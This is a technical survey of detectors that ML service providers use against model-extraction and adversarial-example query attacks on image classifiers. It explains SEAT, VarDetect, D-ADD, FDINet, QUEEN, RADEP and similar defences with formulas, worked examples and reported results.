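Chen and colleagues wanted to catch people who craft adversarial examples by querying the deployed model directly, without training a substitute. Such an attacker sends thousands of slightly different versions of one image and watches how the label changes. The detector handles each query as follows:

1. It encodes the image as 256 numbers.
2. It finds the 50 nearest encodings in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one.
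3. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query. The provider can then clear the history and ban the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries, which makes it harder for the attacker to work out what triggered the ban.

The search covers the account's whole stored history, regardless of the labels the deployed model assigned. A perturbation that changes the label therefore doesn't hide a query's parent, although it can with PRADA.

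To build the encoder, the team trained a small network to classify CIFAR-10 images and replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers. They then trained it further on pairs of images. In a positive pair, one image is an altered copy of the other. The alterations include noise, shifts, rotations, cropping and changes of brightness or contrast. A negative pair consists of two different training images. For a positive pair with encodings e_i and e_p, and a negative pair with encodings e_j and e_n, the loss is

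L = ‖e_i − e_p‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e_j − e_n‖²)

The first term pulls altered copies together. The second pushes different images apart until the distance between them reaches the margin m, which the team set to √10, or about 3.2. A positive pair at distance 1 adds 1 to the loss. A negative pair adds 10 − 4 = 6 at distance 2 and nothing at distance 4.

An encoder trained this way should recognise queries made with COLOR, since shifting a whole colour channel is much like changing the brightness. Encodings also take less storage, because each has a twelfth as many numbers as a 32 × 32 colour image. The provider doesn't have to keep customers' pictures either.

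Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 50 of its 50,000 images, if someone sent the whole set in random order. They then ran two attacks on a classifier with 92% accuracy. NES, which estimates the gradient from the labels of random nearby points, needed 325,200 queries on average to produce one adversarial example and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack, which moves along the decision boundary towards the original image, needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks triggered about one detection per 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate because the detector needs 50 stored queries before it can check the next one.

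The team did not test extraction attacks, and the detector would probably be slower against perturbed seeds. NES concentrates its queries on one image, while an extraction attack spreads them over all its seeds. With 100 seeds, each family has only 32 members after five rounds and 3,200 queries, so the 50 nearest neighbours of any query still include unrelated images, which raise the average distance. Families don't pass 50 members until the attacker has sent about 5,000 queries, although the average could fall below the threshold sooner if the members are very close together. On an easy task such as MNIST, the attacker would have a good copy well before 5,000 queries.

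### Counting similar pairs

Zhang, Chen and Wagner adapted the idea to model extraction in 2021 with SEAT, short for Similarity Encoder by Adversarial Training. (Wagner worked on both detectors, but the two Chens are different people.) SEAT works in four steps:

1. The provider trains a similarity encoder. This takes only normal data, as 张 (2023), in *深度神经网络模型窃取检测*, a set of lecture slides on detecting model theft, explains.
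2. SEAT encodes each new query and compares it with the account's earlier ones.
3. It counts two queries as a similar pair if their encodings are closer than a set distance.
4. When the number of similar pairs passes a limit, the provider cancels the account.

Adversarial training, the method used in the first step, addresses a weakness of Chen and colleagues' encoder, which learned to ignore random alterations. Gradient-based perturbations are not random, and an encoder is a neural network too, so a small perturbation might move an image's encoding a long way. In adversarial training, a search finds the perturbation δ, up to a maximum size ε, that moves an image's encoding furthest. The training step then pulls that encoding back. With E for the encoder and the same kind of loss as before, the goal can be written as

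min over E of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖E(x_i) − E(x_i + δ)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(x_j) − E(x_n)‖²) ]

Counting pairs suits perturbed seeds because every family adds to the same total, so SEAT can detect an attack before any one family grows large. An attacker with 100 seeds creates 100 parent-child pairs in the first round, by the 200th query. After the second round, each family has four members and six possible pairs, for a total of up to 600 pairs among 400 queries.

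An attacker who sends unrelated photographs creates similar pairs only by accident, so in principle SEAT misses Knockoff Nets. Like PRADA, it should miss CloudLeak when each query starts from a new photograph.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINet*, used SEAT as a baseline for their own detector. For SEAT's encoder, they fine-tuned the deployed model for 20 epochs. They generated 50,000 queries with each of six attacks and scored them in batches of 50 or 500. The deployed models classified CIFAR-10 images, GTSRB traffic signs, celebrity faces by gender, and skin lesions. The table gives the percentage of 500-query batches that SEAT flagged. DFME and DaST are data-free attacks.

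| Deployed model | Normal batches | Jacobian attack | T-RND | Knockoff Nets | ActiveThief | DFME | DaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 91 | 90 | 55 | 45 | 75 | 77 |
| GTSRB | 4 | 74 | 77 | 65 | 55 | 89 | 85 |
| Faces | 0 | 89 | 79 | 0 | 0 | 79 | 90 |
| Skin lesions | 2 | 69 | 73 | 62 | 63 | 81 | 87 |

SEAT detected 69% to 91% of the Jacobian batches with few false alarms. PRADA detected 97% to 100% of them, but also flagged 36% of normal batches for the CIFAR-10 model and 1% to 9% for the other models.

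SEAT was almost useless on batches of 50 queries. It flagged between 4% and 10% of the Jacobian batches, and on GTSRB it flagged normal batches slightly more often than Jacobian ones. A batch of 50 contains 1,225 pairs of queries and a batch of 500 contains 124,750, so ten times as many queries give SEAT about a hundred times as many chances to find a match. Short batches are even less informative because the basic attack perturbs every sample in its set in turn. With 100 seeds, 50 consecutive queries could come from 50 different seeds and contain no related pair.

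Yao and colleagues list SEAT among the detectors that don't cover attacks using natural images. It caught none of these attacks on the face model, but 45% to 65% of them on the other three models. An encoder fine-tuned from the deployed model may place unfamiliar images too close together, because that model wasn't trained to tell them apart. If so, SEAT was partly detecting unfamiliar content, and a provider shouldn't rely on that effect.

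Near-duplicate queries from honest customers could be a bigger problem for a learned encoder than for pixel distance. Chen and colleagues trained their encoder to treat a shifted, rotated or cropped copy as the same image, and successive photographs of one road sign differ in much the same ways. Their false-alarm rate of 0.1% applies to a random stream of separate images, so it doesn't cover customers who send video frames.

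### Comparing an account with the training data

Pal and colleagues introduced VarDetect in their 2021 work on stateful detection. It checks whether an account's latest 100 queries, taken together, resemble the deployed model's training data, and doesn't look for related queries among them.

VarDetect's encoder comes from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, and the decoder reconstructs the image from it. A variational encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and training pushes these towards a chosen bell curve. VarDetect uses two bell curves in 32 dimensions, both with a standard deviation of 1. Training pushes genuine images towards the curve centred on 0 in every dimension and outliers towards the curve centred on 5 in every dimension. The centres are √(32 × 25) ≈ 28 apart.

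The provider can make the outliers without examples of attacks. Pal and colleagues made theirs by blending each training image with random noise. They chose not to use adversarial examples, partly to avoid tailoring the detector to one type of attack.

To compare two sets of codes, VarDetect computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For sets A and B,

MMD(A, B) = ‖ (1/|A|) Σ φ(a) − (1/|B|) Σ φ(b) ‖

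The function φ maps each code to a point in a space with many more dimensions, and MMD is the distance between the average points of the two sets. In that space, the averages also reflect the spread and shape of each set. There is no need to compute φ itself, because squaring the formula leaves only averages of a kernel K, a function that measures how similar two codes are:

MMD² = average K(a, a′) + average K(b, b′) − 2 × average K(a, b)

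A Gaussian kernel, K(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²), equals 1 for identical codes and approaches 0 as they move apart. VarDetect sums five such kernels, with σ = 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, to pick up both fine and coarse differences.

Suppose each code is a single number, σ is 1 and the normal data are {0, 1}. An account with {0.5, 1.5} is similar. The average kernel value is 0.803 within each set, including each number's comparison with itself, and 0.743 between the sets. MMD is √(0.803 + 0.803 − 1.486) ≈ 0.35. For an account with {5, 6}, the kernel values between the sets are almost zero and MMD rises to 1.27. MMD also separates sets with the same mean, such as {−2, 2} and {0, 0}, for which it is 1.11.

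VarDetect keeps each account's queries in a queue, and once the queue is full, it checks the account again with every new query. To save computation, it averages the MMD over 100 pairs of random samples, each pair with 20 codes from the account and 20 from the training data. It raises an alarm if this average exceeds a threshold.

Pal and colleagues tested it on models for Fashion-MNIST, GTSRB and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They tried thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5, and the table shows the highest one that still raised an alarm. A lower number means the queries looked more like the training data.

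| Deployed model | Jacobian attack | ActiveThief (natural images) | Random synthetic images | Customers with images of new classes | Ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GTSRB | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SVHN | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 flagged every attack and no customers. On GTSRB and SVHN, the Jacobian attack stood out more than the natural images did, which is surprising because its queries begin as genuine samples. VarDetect's outliers are genuine images with added noise, and the encoder probably represents Jacobian-perturbed images similarly. If that is the reason, a smaller step size should make the attack harder to detect. Pal and colleagues don't report how detection changes with the step size.

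Pal and colleagues blocked each attacker at the first alarm and measured the accuracy of the copied model. Blocking lowered accuracy much less for perturbed-seed attacks than for attacks that use natural images. The table compares the copies from blocked attacks with those from undefended attacks of 100,000 queries.

| Deployed model | Jacobian attack, undefended | Jacobian attack, blocked | T-RND, undefended | T-RND, blocked | ActiveThief, undefended | ActiveThief, blocked |
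|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.7% | 75.5% | 82.9% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 12.2% |
| GTSRB | 90.4% | 54.1% | 85.1% | 57.4% | 84.5% | 6.7% |
| SVHN | 71.1% | 41.4% | 68.8% | 36.2% | 82.5% | 15.7% |

(These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives higher accuracies for the undefended ActiveThief copies, but they match the appendix's transfer rates for adversarial examples, so they are probably a copying error. The threshold was 0.25 according to the main text and 0.5 according to the appendix, which matters because 0.25 would also flag some customers with images of new classes.)

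On Fashion-MNIST, the blocked Jacobian attacker lost only nine percentage points, probably because, as with PRADA, the alarm comes after the attacker has the labels for the seeds. An ActiveThief attacker blocked at the same stage has a small set of mostly irrelevant photographs. Blocking also did little against reconnaissance on Fashion-MNIST, where adversarial examples built on the Jacobian copy fooled the deployed model 63.1% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the undefended attack. The fall was larger on SVHN, from 82.3% to 53.5%.

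### Class-by-class statistics in a short window

*Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also compares an account's queries with the training data, but it does so class by class and with far fewer queries. Its defence, D-ADD, needs no extra encoder because it uses the features that the deployed model computes just before it predicts a class.

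The provider treats the features of each class as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, and stores its mean μʳ and covariance Σʳ. The covariance records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. D-ADD then keeps a sliding window of each account's last N queries. It groups them by predicted class, computes a mean μᵃ and a covariance Σᵃ for each group, and measures the squared Fréchet distance from the stored Gaussian:

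d = ‖μʳ − μᵃ‖² + tr[ Σʳ + Σᵃ − 2(ΣʳΣᵃ)^½ ]

The first term compares the means and the second compares the covariances, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The account's score is the average of d over the classes in the window, weighted by the number of queries in each class.

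A window might hold eight queries with one feature each. Six have the label "cat", with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while the stored mean and standard deviation for cats are 0 and 1. Their distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The other two have the label "dog", with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, against stored values of 4 and 1. Their distance is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. The score is 6/8 × 0.29 + 2/8 × 4.25 = 1.28, and most of it comes from the two dog queries. Because D-ADD compares each class with its own reference, a customer who sends only cat queries doesn't look suspicious just for sending no dog queries.

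When the score passes a threshold, D-ADD answers with a random label. Each new account's window starts full of training images, so honest customers don't get random labels before there is enough data to judge them. A window of 64 queries with 256 features each takes 64 KB, so one gigabyte holds the windows of 16,384 accounts. The defence adds less than 5 milliseconds per query.

Mei and colleagues report FPR95 with normal queries as the positive class, which reverses the metric's usual meaning. Here it is the share of attack queries that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. It was 0% for a CIFAR-10 model queried with CIFAR-100 images, with a window of only eight queries. For a CIFAR-100 model queried with CIFAR-10 images, it was 11.1% even with a window of 256 queries.

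*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, adds a correction for honest customers whose images differ from the training data, for example in background or resolution. Before scoring a query, the detector moves the query's features part of the way towards the centres of the classes to which the deployed model assigns high probability. On CIFAR-100, the share of missed attack queries fell to 4.8% with a window of just 32. But when the normal customers of the CIFAR-10 model sent photographs from a different collection, STL-10, the correction raised the share of missed attack queries from 1.1% to 5.7% with the same window size.

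The original version of D-ADD reduced the accuracy of copies to roughly the level of guessing. Against the CIFAR-10 model, Knockoff Nets produced a copy with 87.1% accuracy without the defense and 10.3% with it. The accuracy of DFME's copy fell from 91.1% to 10.5%, and the accuracy of the copy made by DFMS, a data-free attack that needs only labels, fell from 89.0% to 10.9%. The deployed model's accuracy stayed at 94.27%.

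None of these figures concerns perturbed seeds. Mei and colleagues left out Jacobian-type attacks because the resulting copies have low accuracy. That is reasonable for a defence against theft, but it leaves reconnaissance untested. D-ADD also relies on the assumption that normal queries resemble the training data more closely than attack queries do. This assumption is weaker for perturbed seeds, since each one starts as a genuine image. Perturbation may still push their features away from the class centre, particularly near a decision boundary, which would raise the score.

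The covariance term is unlikely to reveal that queries share a seed. With eight queries and ten classes, most groups contain one or two images. A single image has no spread, so its distance is the squared distance from the class mean plus a constant for that class. With groups this small, D-ADD mostly averages single-query scores. Mei and colleagues suggest that a provider could also look for unusually many near-identical features in an account. That check would target perturbed seeds more directly, but the score they tested does not include it.

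## Statistics of a single query

Unlike D-ADD, which uses a short window, a query-level detector uses only one image and whatever the deployed model computes from it, such as class probabilities and hidden-layer features.

### The deployed model's confidence

The simplest score is the highest class probability. A classifier is usually more confident about images that resemble its training data than about unfamiliar ones. With a threshold τ of 0.7, a detector would accept a query with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 and flag one with 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The deployed model already computes these probabilities, so the provider can use them even if customers see only the label.

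*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) compared this score for three kinds of query to a CIFAR-10 model: ordinary test images, CIFAR-100 photographs from a Knockoff Nets attack, and images from the Jacobian attack. Queries from both attacks tended to get lower probabilities than the test images. Kariyappa and Qureshi concluded that existing extraction attacks always rely on out-of-distribution queries.

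Low confidence on the Jacobian attack's queries has another possible explanation. Their version uses the loss form of the rule, which makes the substitute less confident in the current label. If the substitute resembles the deployed model, the deployed model becomes less confident too. A low probability then means that the query is near a decision boundary, even if its content is familiar. If so, a confidence threshold may miss queries made with COLOR or with the original Jacobian formula taken literally, since neither pushes images towards a boundary.

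Neural networks are also sometimes very confident about images unlike anything in their training data. Outlier exposure is a training method that tries to correct this. The provider collects an auxiliary set of outliers and trains the model to give flat predictions on them, with the same probability for every class. The training loss is

average L(f(x), y) + γ × average L(f(o), u)

Here f is the deployed model, x is a training image with label y, o is an outlier, and u is the flat prediction, which gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K. L is the cross-entropy loss, and γ is the weight of the second term. With ten classes, the loss on an outlier is lowest, at 2.30, when the prediction is flat. If the model gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each, the loss is 4.15.

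Kariyappa and Qureshi used handwritten Japanese characters as outliers for their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models, ImageNet photographs for CIFAR-10, and indoor scenes for a model that recognises flowers. None of these outliers is a perturbed version of a genuine sample.

### How Adaptive Misinformation uses the score

Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, Adaptive Misinformation, gives wrong answers to queries with low confidence. The provider trains a second network, f̂, to assign the correct class as little probability as possible. For each query, the service mixes the two networks' outputs:

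answer = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(p − τ)))

Here p is the deployed model's highest class probability and ν sets how sharply the mixture changes around the threshold τ. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the change nearly instantaneous as p crosses τ. The share of the answer that comes from f̂ is 0.7% when p is 0.005 above τ and 99.3% when p is 0.005 below it.

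The detector is query-level because α depends only on the current query. It worked well against attacks that used natural images. When the attacker used ImageNet photographs to copy the flower model, the copy reached only 14.3% accuracy. Prediction Poisoning, a defence that alters the probabilities for every query, reduced the deployed model's accuracy by a similar amount but let the copy reach 63.6%.

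The advantage was much smaller against the Jacobian attack, which used 150 seeds, six rounds and a step size of 0.1. When the attacker kept only the top label from each answer, Adaptive Misinformation did about as well as Prediction Poisoning or slightly better. These results are the accuracies of the copies, so they depend on both how many queries the detector caught and how much the wrong answers harmed the copies.

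### Why a perturbed seed looks normal

A slightly altered genuine sample is still in-distribution. Outlier exposure trains a digit classifier to have low confidence on Japanese characters, but it also trains it to have high confidence on thousands of handwritten 7s, and a 7 whose pixel values have changed by 0.1 still looks like one of them. In *SAME*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured an AUROC of only about 60% for outlier exposure against Jacobian queries on MNIST, and 74% on CIFAR-10. They also found that an autoencoder trained on normal images reconstructs Jacobian queries about as accurately as normal ones, so the problem extends beyond classifier confidence.

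Detection is harder still because honest customers send blurred, badly lit or ambiguous images, which the model may classify with low confidence. Mei and colleagues argue that detectors that judge queries one at a time raise too many false alarms because some legitimate queries differ more from the training data than attack queries do. If they are right, no threshold on that difference can catch the perturbed seeds without also flagging these customers.

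A query's nearness to a decision boundary is a more promising clue. But the substitute model's boundaries are inaccurate at first, so a score based on confidence should work best late in the attack, after the attacker has made the most valuable queries.

### Distances inside the deployed model

FDINet, the detector that Yao and colleagues compared with SEAT and PRADA, examines the deployed model's features at several layers. An image might look ordinary in its pixels or final probabilities but produce unusual features along the way. The detector works as follows:

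1. For each class, the provider chooses K training images that the deployed model classifies with high confidence. These are the anchors.
2. When a query arrives, the deployed model predicts its class, c. FDINet records the query's features at L layers and measures their distances from the features of the anchors for class c.
3. A small neural network takes all K × L distances and votes on whether the query is malicious.
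4. FDINet averages the votes over a batch of queries from one account and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The distance in step 2 is the feature distortion index. For layer l and anchor j,

I(l, j) = ‖fˡ(x) − fˡ(a_cj)‖

where fˡ gives the features at layer l and a_cj is the j-th anchor of class c. Suppose a layer has two features and the class has anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A query at (1, 1) has an index of 1 for both anchors, while a query at (4, 4) has an index of 5 for both. For CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues used 100 anchors per class and five layers, which gives 500 distances per query. They used 20 anchors per class for their other models.

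Comparing a query only with its predicted class should help detect perturbed seeds. If a perturbation makes the model classify a cat image as a dog, FDINet compares the image with dog anchors, but its features at the earlier layers probably still look like a cat's.

Yao and colleagues trained the voting network to separate the deployed model's training data from other natural images of the same general kind, such as photographs from CINIC-10 for the CIFAR-10 model. They used no perturbed seeds in training, so any success against the Jacobian attack has to come from features that perturbed seeds share with those other images.

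The table shows the percentage of batches that FDINet flagged.

| Deployed model | Jacobian attack, batches of 50 | T-RND, batches of 50 | Normal batches of 50 | Jacobian attack, batches of 500 | T-RND, batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 2.6–4.1 | 91 | 93 |
| GTSRB | 90.3 | 90.4 | 0 | 88 | 87 |
| Faces | 96.6 | 97.1 | 0.1–0.3 | 95 | 96 |
| Skin lesions | 92.8 | 93.2 | 0 | 94 | 94 |

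FDINet flagged no normal batches of 500 queries. With batches of 50, it did far better than SEAT, which caught between 3.8% and 11.4% of the Jacobian and T-RND batches. PRADA caught none because 50 queries are too few for it to raise an alarm.

Increasing the batch size from 50 to 500 queries barely changed the detection rate. If every attack query had the same independent chance of a malicious vote, the larger batches should separate much more cleanly. The missed batches probably share some property that makes them hard to detect even with more votes. For example, they might all come from one stage of the attack, which would matter a great deal if that stage were the beginning.

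### Why FDINet needs a batch

FDINet computes its index for a single query, but in practice it does not detect attacks from one query alone. Yao and colleagues explain that one query carries too little information and that relying on it would cause many false alarms. For normal customers, the average share of malicious votes was as high as 34.6% on CIFAR-10 and 44.2% on GTSRB.

Voting across a batch of queries makes a weak per-query score more reliable. Suppose the network labels 30% of normal queries and 70% of attack queries as malicious. For a single query, the false-alarm rate is 30%. In a batch of 50, a normal customer gets 15 malicious labels on average and an attacker gets 35, with a standard deviation of 3.2 in both cases if the labels are independent. A threshold of 25 is about three standard deviations from both averages, so mistakes are rare.

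*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested FDINet on individual queries to a CIFAR-10 model, using 200 normal images and 200 queries from each of two data-free attacks. FDINet flagged 53% of the normal images. It flagged every query from one attack, DisGUIDE, but only 54.5% of those from the other, MAZE, so it barely separated MAZE's queries from normal ones. The test included no perturbed seeds, but a 53% false-alarm rate would rule out using FDINet on single queries, whatever the attack.

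Batching adds little overhead to FDINet because the provider needs to keep only the last 50 votes (50 bits) for each account, and no images or encodings. An attacker can still stay below the batch size by spreading queries over many accounts.

### How much a query reveals

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measures how useful a truthful answer would be to an attacker instead of how unusual the query looks. It treats the most typical queries as the most sensitive. In a preliminary test on MNIST, classifiers trained on 500 images per class from near the centre of each class in feature space were clearly better than those trained on the same number from the edges.

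QUEEN first uses a small network to reduce the deployed model's features to two numbers, z. For each class y, the provider stores the centre c of the training images and their average distance from it, d̄. The sensitivity of a query is

s = ½ erfc((‖z − c‖ − d̄) / d̄)

The complementary error function, erfc, falls smoothly from 2 to 0 as its argument rises. A query at the centre has a sensitivity of 0.92, one at the average distance has 0.50, and one at twice that distance has 0.08.

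This ranking may underrate queries made from perturbed seeds. Gradient-based perturbations push images towards decision boundaries, so QUEEN should assign them low sensitivity, even though the attacker makes these queries to learn the boundaries. The MNIST test doesn't resolve this, because its classifiers were trained from scratch. An attacker with genuine seeds already has some central images and may gain more from images near the boundaries.

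The sensitivity of one query does not trigger QUEEN's main response. QUEEN adds up the sensitivities of an account's queries for each class:

total = (r² / d̄²) × Σ s²

QUEEN counts each recorded query as a small circle of radius r and skips queries that are too close to earlier ones or further than d̄ from the centre. If r is a tenth of d̄, a query at the centre adds 0.0085, so 24 such queries would bring the total to 0.2, the threshold in the main experiments. Once the total reaches the threshold, QUEEN returns false probabilities intended to push the substitute model's training in the wrong direction. This part requires a stored record for each account.

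QUEEN has one rule that applies to single queries. If a query lies further than d̄ from its class centre, QUEEN immediately alters the probabilities without changing the top label. Because d̄ is only the average distance, the rule also affects a large share of ordinary images.

Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN and Adaptive Misinformation against T-RND. The table gives the copies' accuracy in per cent. CUB200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, and Caltech256 covers 256 kinds of object.

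| Deployed model | Attacker trains on | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | probabilities | 74.4 | 60.9 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | labels only | 63.5 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | probabilities | 41.4 | 30.6 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | labels only | 22.3 | 15.3 | 20.4 |
| CUB200 | probabilities | 64.2 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| CUB200 | labels only | 30.7 | 23.7 | 23.3 |
| Caltech256 | probabilities | 64.7 | 38.9 | 0.4 |
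| Caltech256 | labels only | 28.9 | 24.9 | 23.2 |

(For CIFAR-10 with probabilities and no defence, the paper gives 63.5% in one row and 74.4% in others. The lower figure matches the labels-only result exactly and is probably a copying error.)

QUEEN reduced the copies' accuracy to chance when the attacker trained on the probabilities. When the attacker trained on only the top label, the copies' accuracy fell by only two points on the CIFAR models and six or seven on the others. QUEEN therefore succeeds mostly by corrupting the probabilities, and these results are weak evidence of whether the sensitivity score can recognise an attack. Adaptive Misinformation does return wrong labels, but it lowered the accuracy of the labels-only copies by just four to eight points, which suggests that its detector missed many of the attacker's queries. Both defences reduced the deployed model's own accuracy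 by about two to four points.

The seeds in this experiment were also unusual, because the attacker perturbed 1,000 photographs from general collections (Tiny ImageNet or ImageNet) instead of samples from the deployed model's own data. That should have made the queries easier for Adaptive Misinformation to recognise as unfamiliar, so it might perform worse against an attacker who has such samples.

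### Several measures of uncertainty in RADEP

RADEP, the 2025 defence by Chakraborty and colleagues, combines four measures of the deployed model's uncertainty into one score:

U(x) = α₁(1 − P) + α₂H + α₃(1 − M) + α₄σ

P is the highest class probability. H is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. M is the margin between the two most likely classes. The last measure, σ, estimates the uncertainty of the model's prediction, for example by running the model several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs vary. The provider sets the weights α using validation data and flags queries that score above a threshold.

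With all four weights set to 0.25, a query with probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 and a σ of 0.01 scores 0.08. A query close to a boundary, with probabilities of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06 and a σ of 0.10, scores 0.62. Most of the difference comes from P, H and M, which all summarise the same list of probabilities, so only σ can add information that the list doesn't contain.

RADEP's detector computes an uncertainty score for each query, but it also has a behavioural part that examines an account's queries together. This part divides the queries into fixed intervals and checks for abnormal query rates or unusually low variance. Perturbed seeds could well trigger the variance check, since images made from the same seed are similar.

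The table compares RADEP with the out-of-distribution detector from Adaptive Misinformation. Accuracy is the percentage of queries a detector classified correctly. F1 combines the share of attack queries it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Deployed model | Attack | Out-of-distribution detector, accuracy | RADEP, accuracy | RADEP, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
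| MNIST | T-RND | 76.2% | 90.6% | 0.91 |
| MNIST | CloudLeak | 72.2% | 87.3% | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | T-RND | 73.1% | 83.7% | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CloudLeak | 66.3% | 76.8% | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | T-RND | 73.4% | 81.9% | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | CloudLeak | 77.0% | 80.3% | 0.80 |
| ImageNette | T-RND | 77.1% | 83.4% | 0.86 |
| ImageNette | CloudLeak | 77.2% | 86.1% | 0.88 |

ImageNette is a ten-class selection of ImageNet photographs. RADEP beat the out-of-distribution detector in every row. It led AMAO, an earlier defence that also combines several methods, by only two to three points.

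These figures describe the whole detector. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test the uncertainty score and the behavioural checks separately, so the results don't show how well RADEP would judge a single query from a new account. The results also don't include a false-alarm rate. If we assume that half the test queries came from the attack, an accuracy of 81.9% and an F1 of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 would mean that RADEP wrongly flagged roughly 16% to 22% of normal queries.

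RADEP also trains the deployed model on adversarial examples. Such training usually makes a model more stable under small perturbations, so it might make the model more confident about the queries the detector is supposed to catch. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this training on its own, and it had little effect on theft. When the attacker received only labels, adversarial training reduced the accuracy of the T-RND copy of the MNIST model from 91.2% to 88.9%, while the full defence reduced it to 65.2%. Most of the protection therefore came from other parts of RADEP, including detection and the altered answers, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

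The reported detection time, less than 0.01 milliseconds per query, probably covers only the arithmetic on predictions the model has already made. If σ requires several runs of the deployed model, those runs would take much longer.

### Newer detectors that need no history

Two other recent detectors do score each query alone, but their designers tested them only on data-free attacks. FlowGuard, which Schwarzer and colleagues designed for systems that detect intrusions into energy networks, estimates how probable a query is under the distribution of normal data. It uses a flow, a network that gradually transforms random noise into realistic samples. Running the flow backwards turns a query x into a noise pattern z, and its log-probability density is

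log p(x) = log p₀(z) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂v/∂z_t) dt

Here p₀ is the density of Gaussian noise, v is the velocity at which the flow moves each point z_t, and the integral corrects for how much the flow stretches the space around that point. In one dimension, a flow that doubles every value carries z = 1 to x = 2. The Gaussian density at 1 is 0.242, so the density at 2 is half that, or 0.121. FlowGuard blocks queries whose density is too low.

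On CIFAR-10, FlowGuard detected 96.5% of MAZE's queries and all of DisGUIDE's, and the results stayed the same when the attacker used 100 accounts. PRADA detected about 84% when the attacker used one account and none when the attacker used 100. But FlowGuard also blocked 17% of normal images, and each result comes from a single run.

It is hard to predict how well a density model would detect perturbed seeds. A perturbed seed has normal content, but the fine pattern that the sign function adds might lower its density enough to notice. Schwarzer and colleagues also warn that density models sometimes assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to their own training data.

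*Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks each query for traces of artificial image generation. The detector passes the query through a fixed, pretrained network and computes how the network's summed output changes with each pixel. Three classifiers then examine the resulting gradient image, which suppresses most of the query's content and leaves finer patterns. Each classifier was trained to distinguish real images from one kind of fake: queries from a data-free attack, images from generative adversarial networks, or images from diffusion models. If any classifier detects a fake, the service adds the same constant to every class probability and rescales them, which flattens the probabilities but keeps the order of the classes. The service also cuts off a customer if more than half of their first 50,000 queries are flagged. Unlike the earlier steps, this requires an account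 record.

Seven data-free attacks produced CIFAR-10 copies with 35% to 94% accuracy when the target model was undefended and 11% to 15% when Model-Guardian protected it. A perturbed seed is a real photograph with a small synthetic change, so it may not carry the traces that these classifiers learned to detect. A provider could train a fourth classifier on perturbed seeds, which are easy to make from its own training images, but that classifier would still have to recognise perturbation methods and step sizes that weren't in its training data.

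## Comparing the deployed model with one trained on reconstructed images

A perturbed seed often gets a normal-looking response from the deployed model, so a detector that examines only this response may miss it. SAME, a detector designed by Xie and colleagues, compares the response with an auxiliary model's prediction for a reconstructed copy of the query. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, makes the copy. The copy should show the same picture as the original, so SAME treats the query as suspicious if the two predictions differ. It scores each query alone and keeps no account history.

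### Cleaning an image and comparing the predictions

Researchers had already used this kind of comparison to detect adversarial examples, although Xie and colleagues cite neither of the two detectors described here. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained an autoencoder on normal images only, so that it would reproduce those well and other images less well. MagNet first checks the reconstruction error, which is the distance between an image and its rebuilt copy. Meng and Chen noticed that a classifier's predictions for the two versions could differ a lot even when this error was small, so they added a check that compares the predictions. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

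JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), with M = ½(P + Q)

where P and Q are the two lists of class probabilities. The result is 0 when they are identical.

When a classifier is very confident, its probabilities can hide a difference between its raw scores for the original image and the copy. Suppose it gives two classes raw scores of 20 and 5 for the original and 12 and 5 for the copy. The first class then gets a probability above 99.9% both times. MagNet divides the raw scores by a temperature before converting them to probabilities. With a temperature of 10, the probabilities are 82% and 67%, and the difference is easy to detect. SAME's formula does not include this step.

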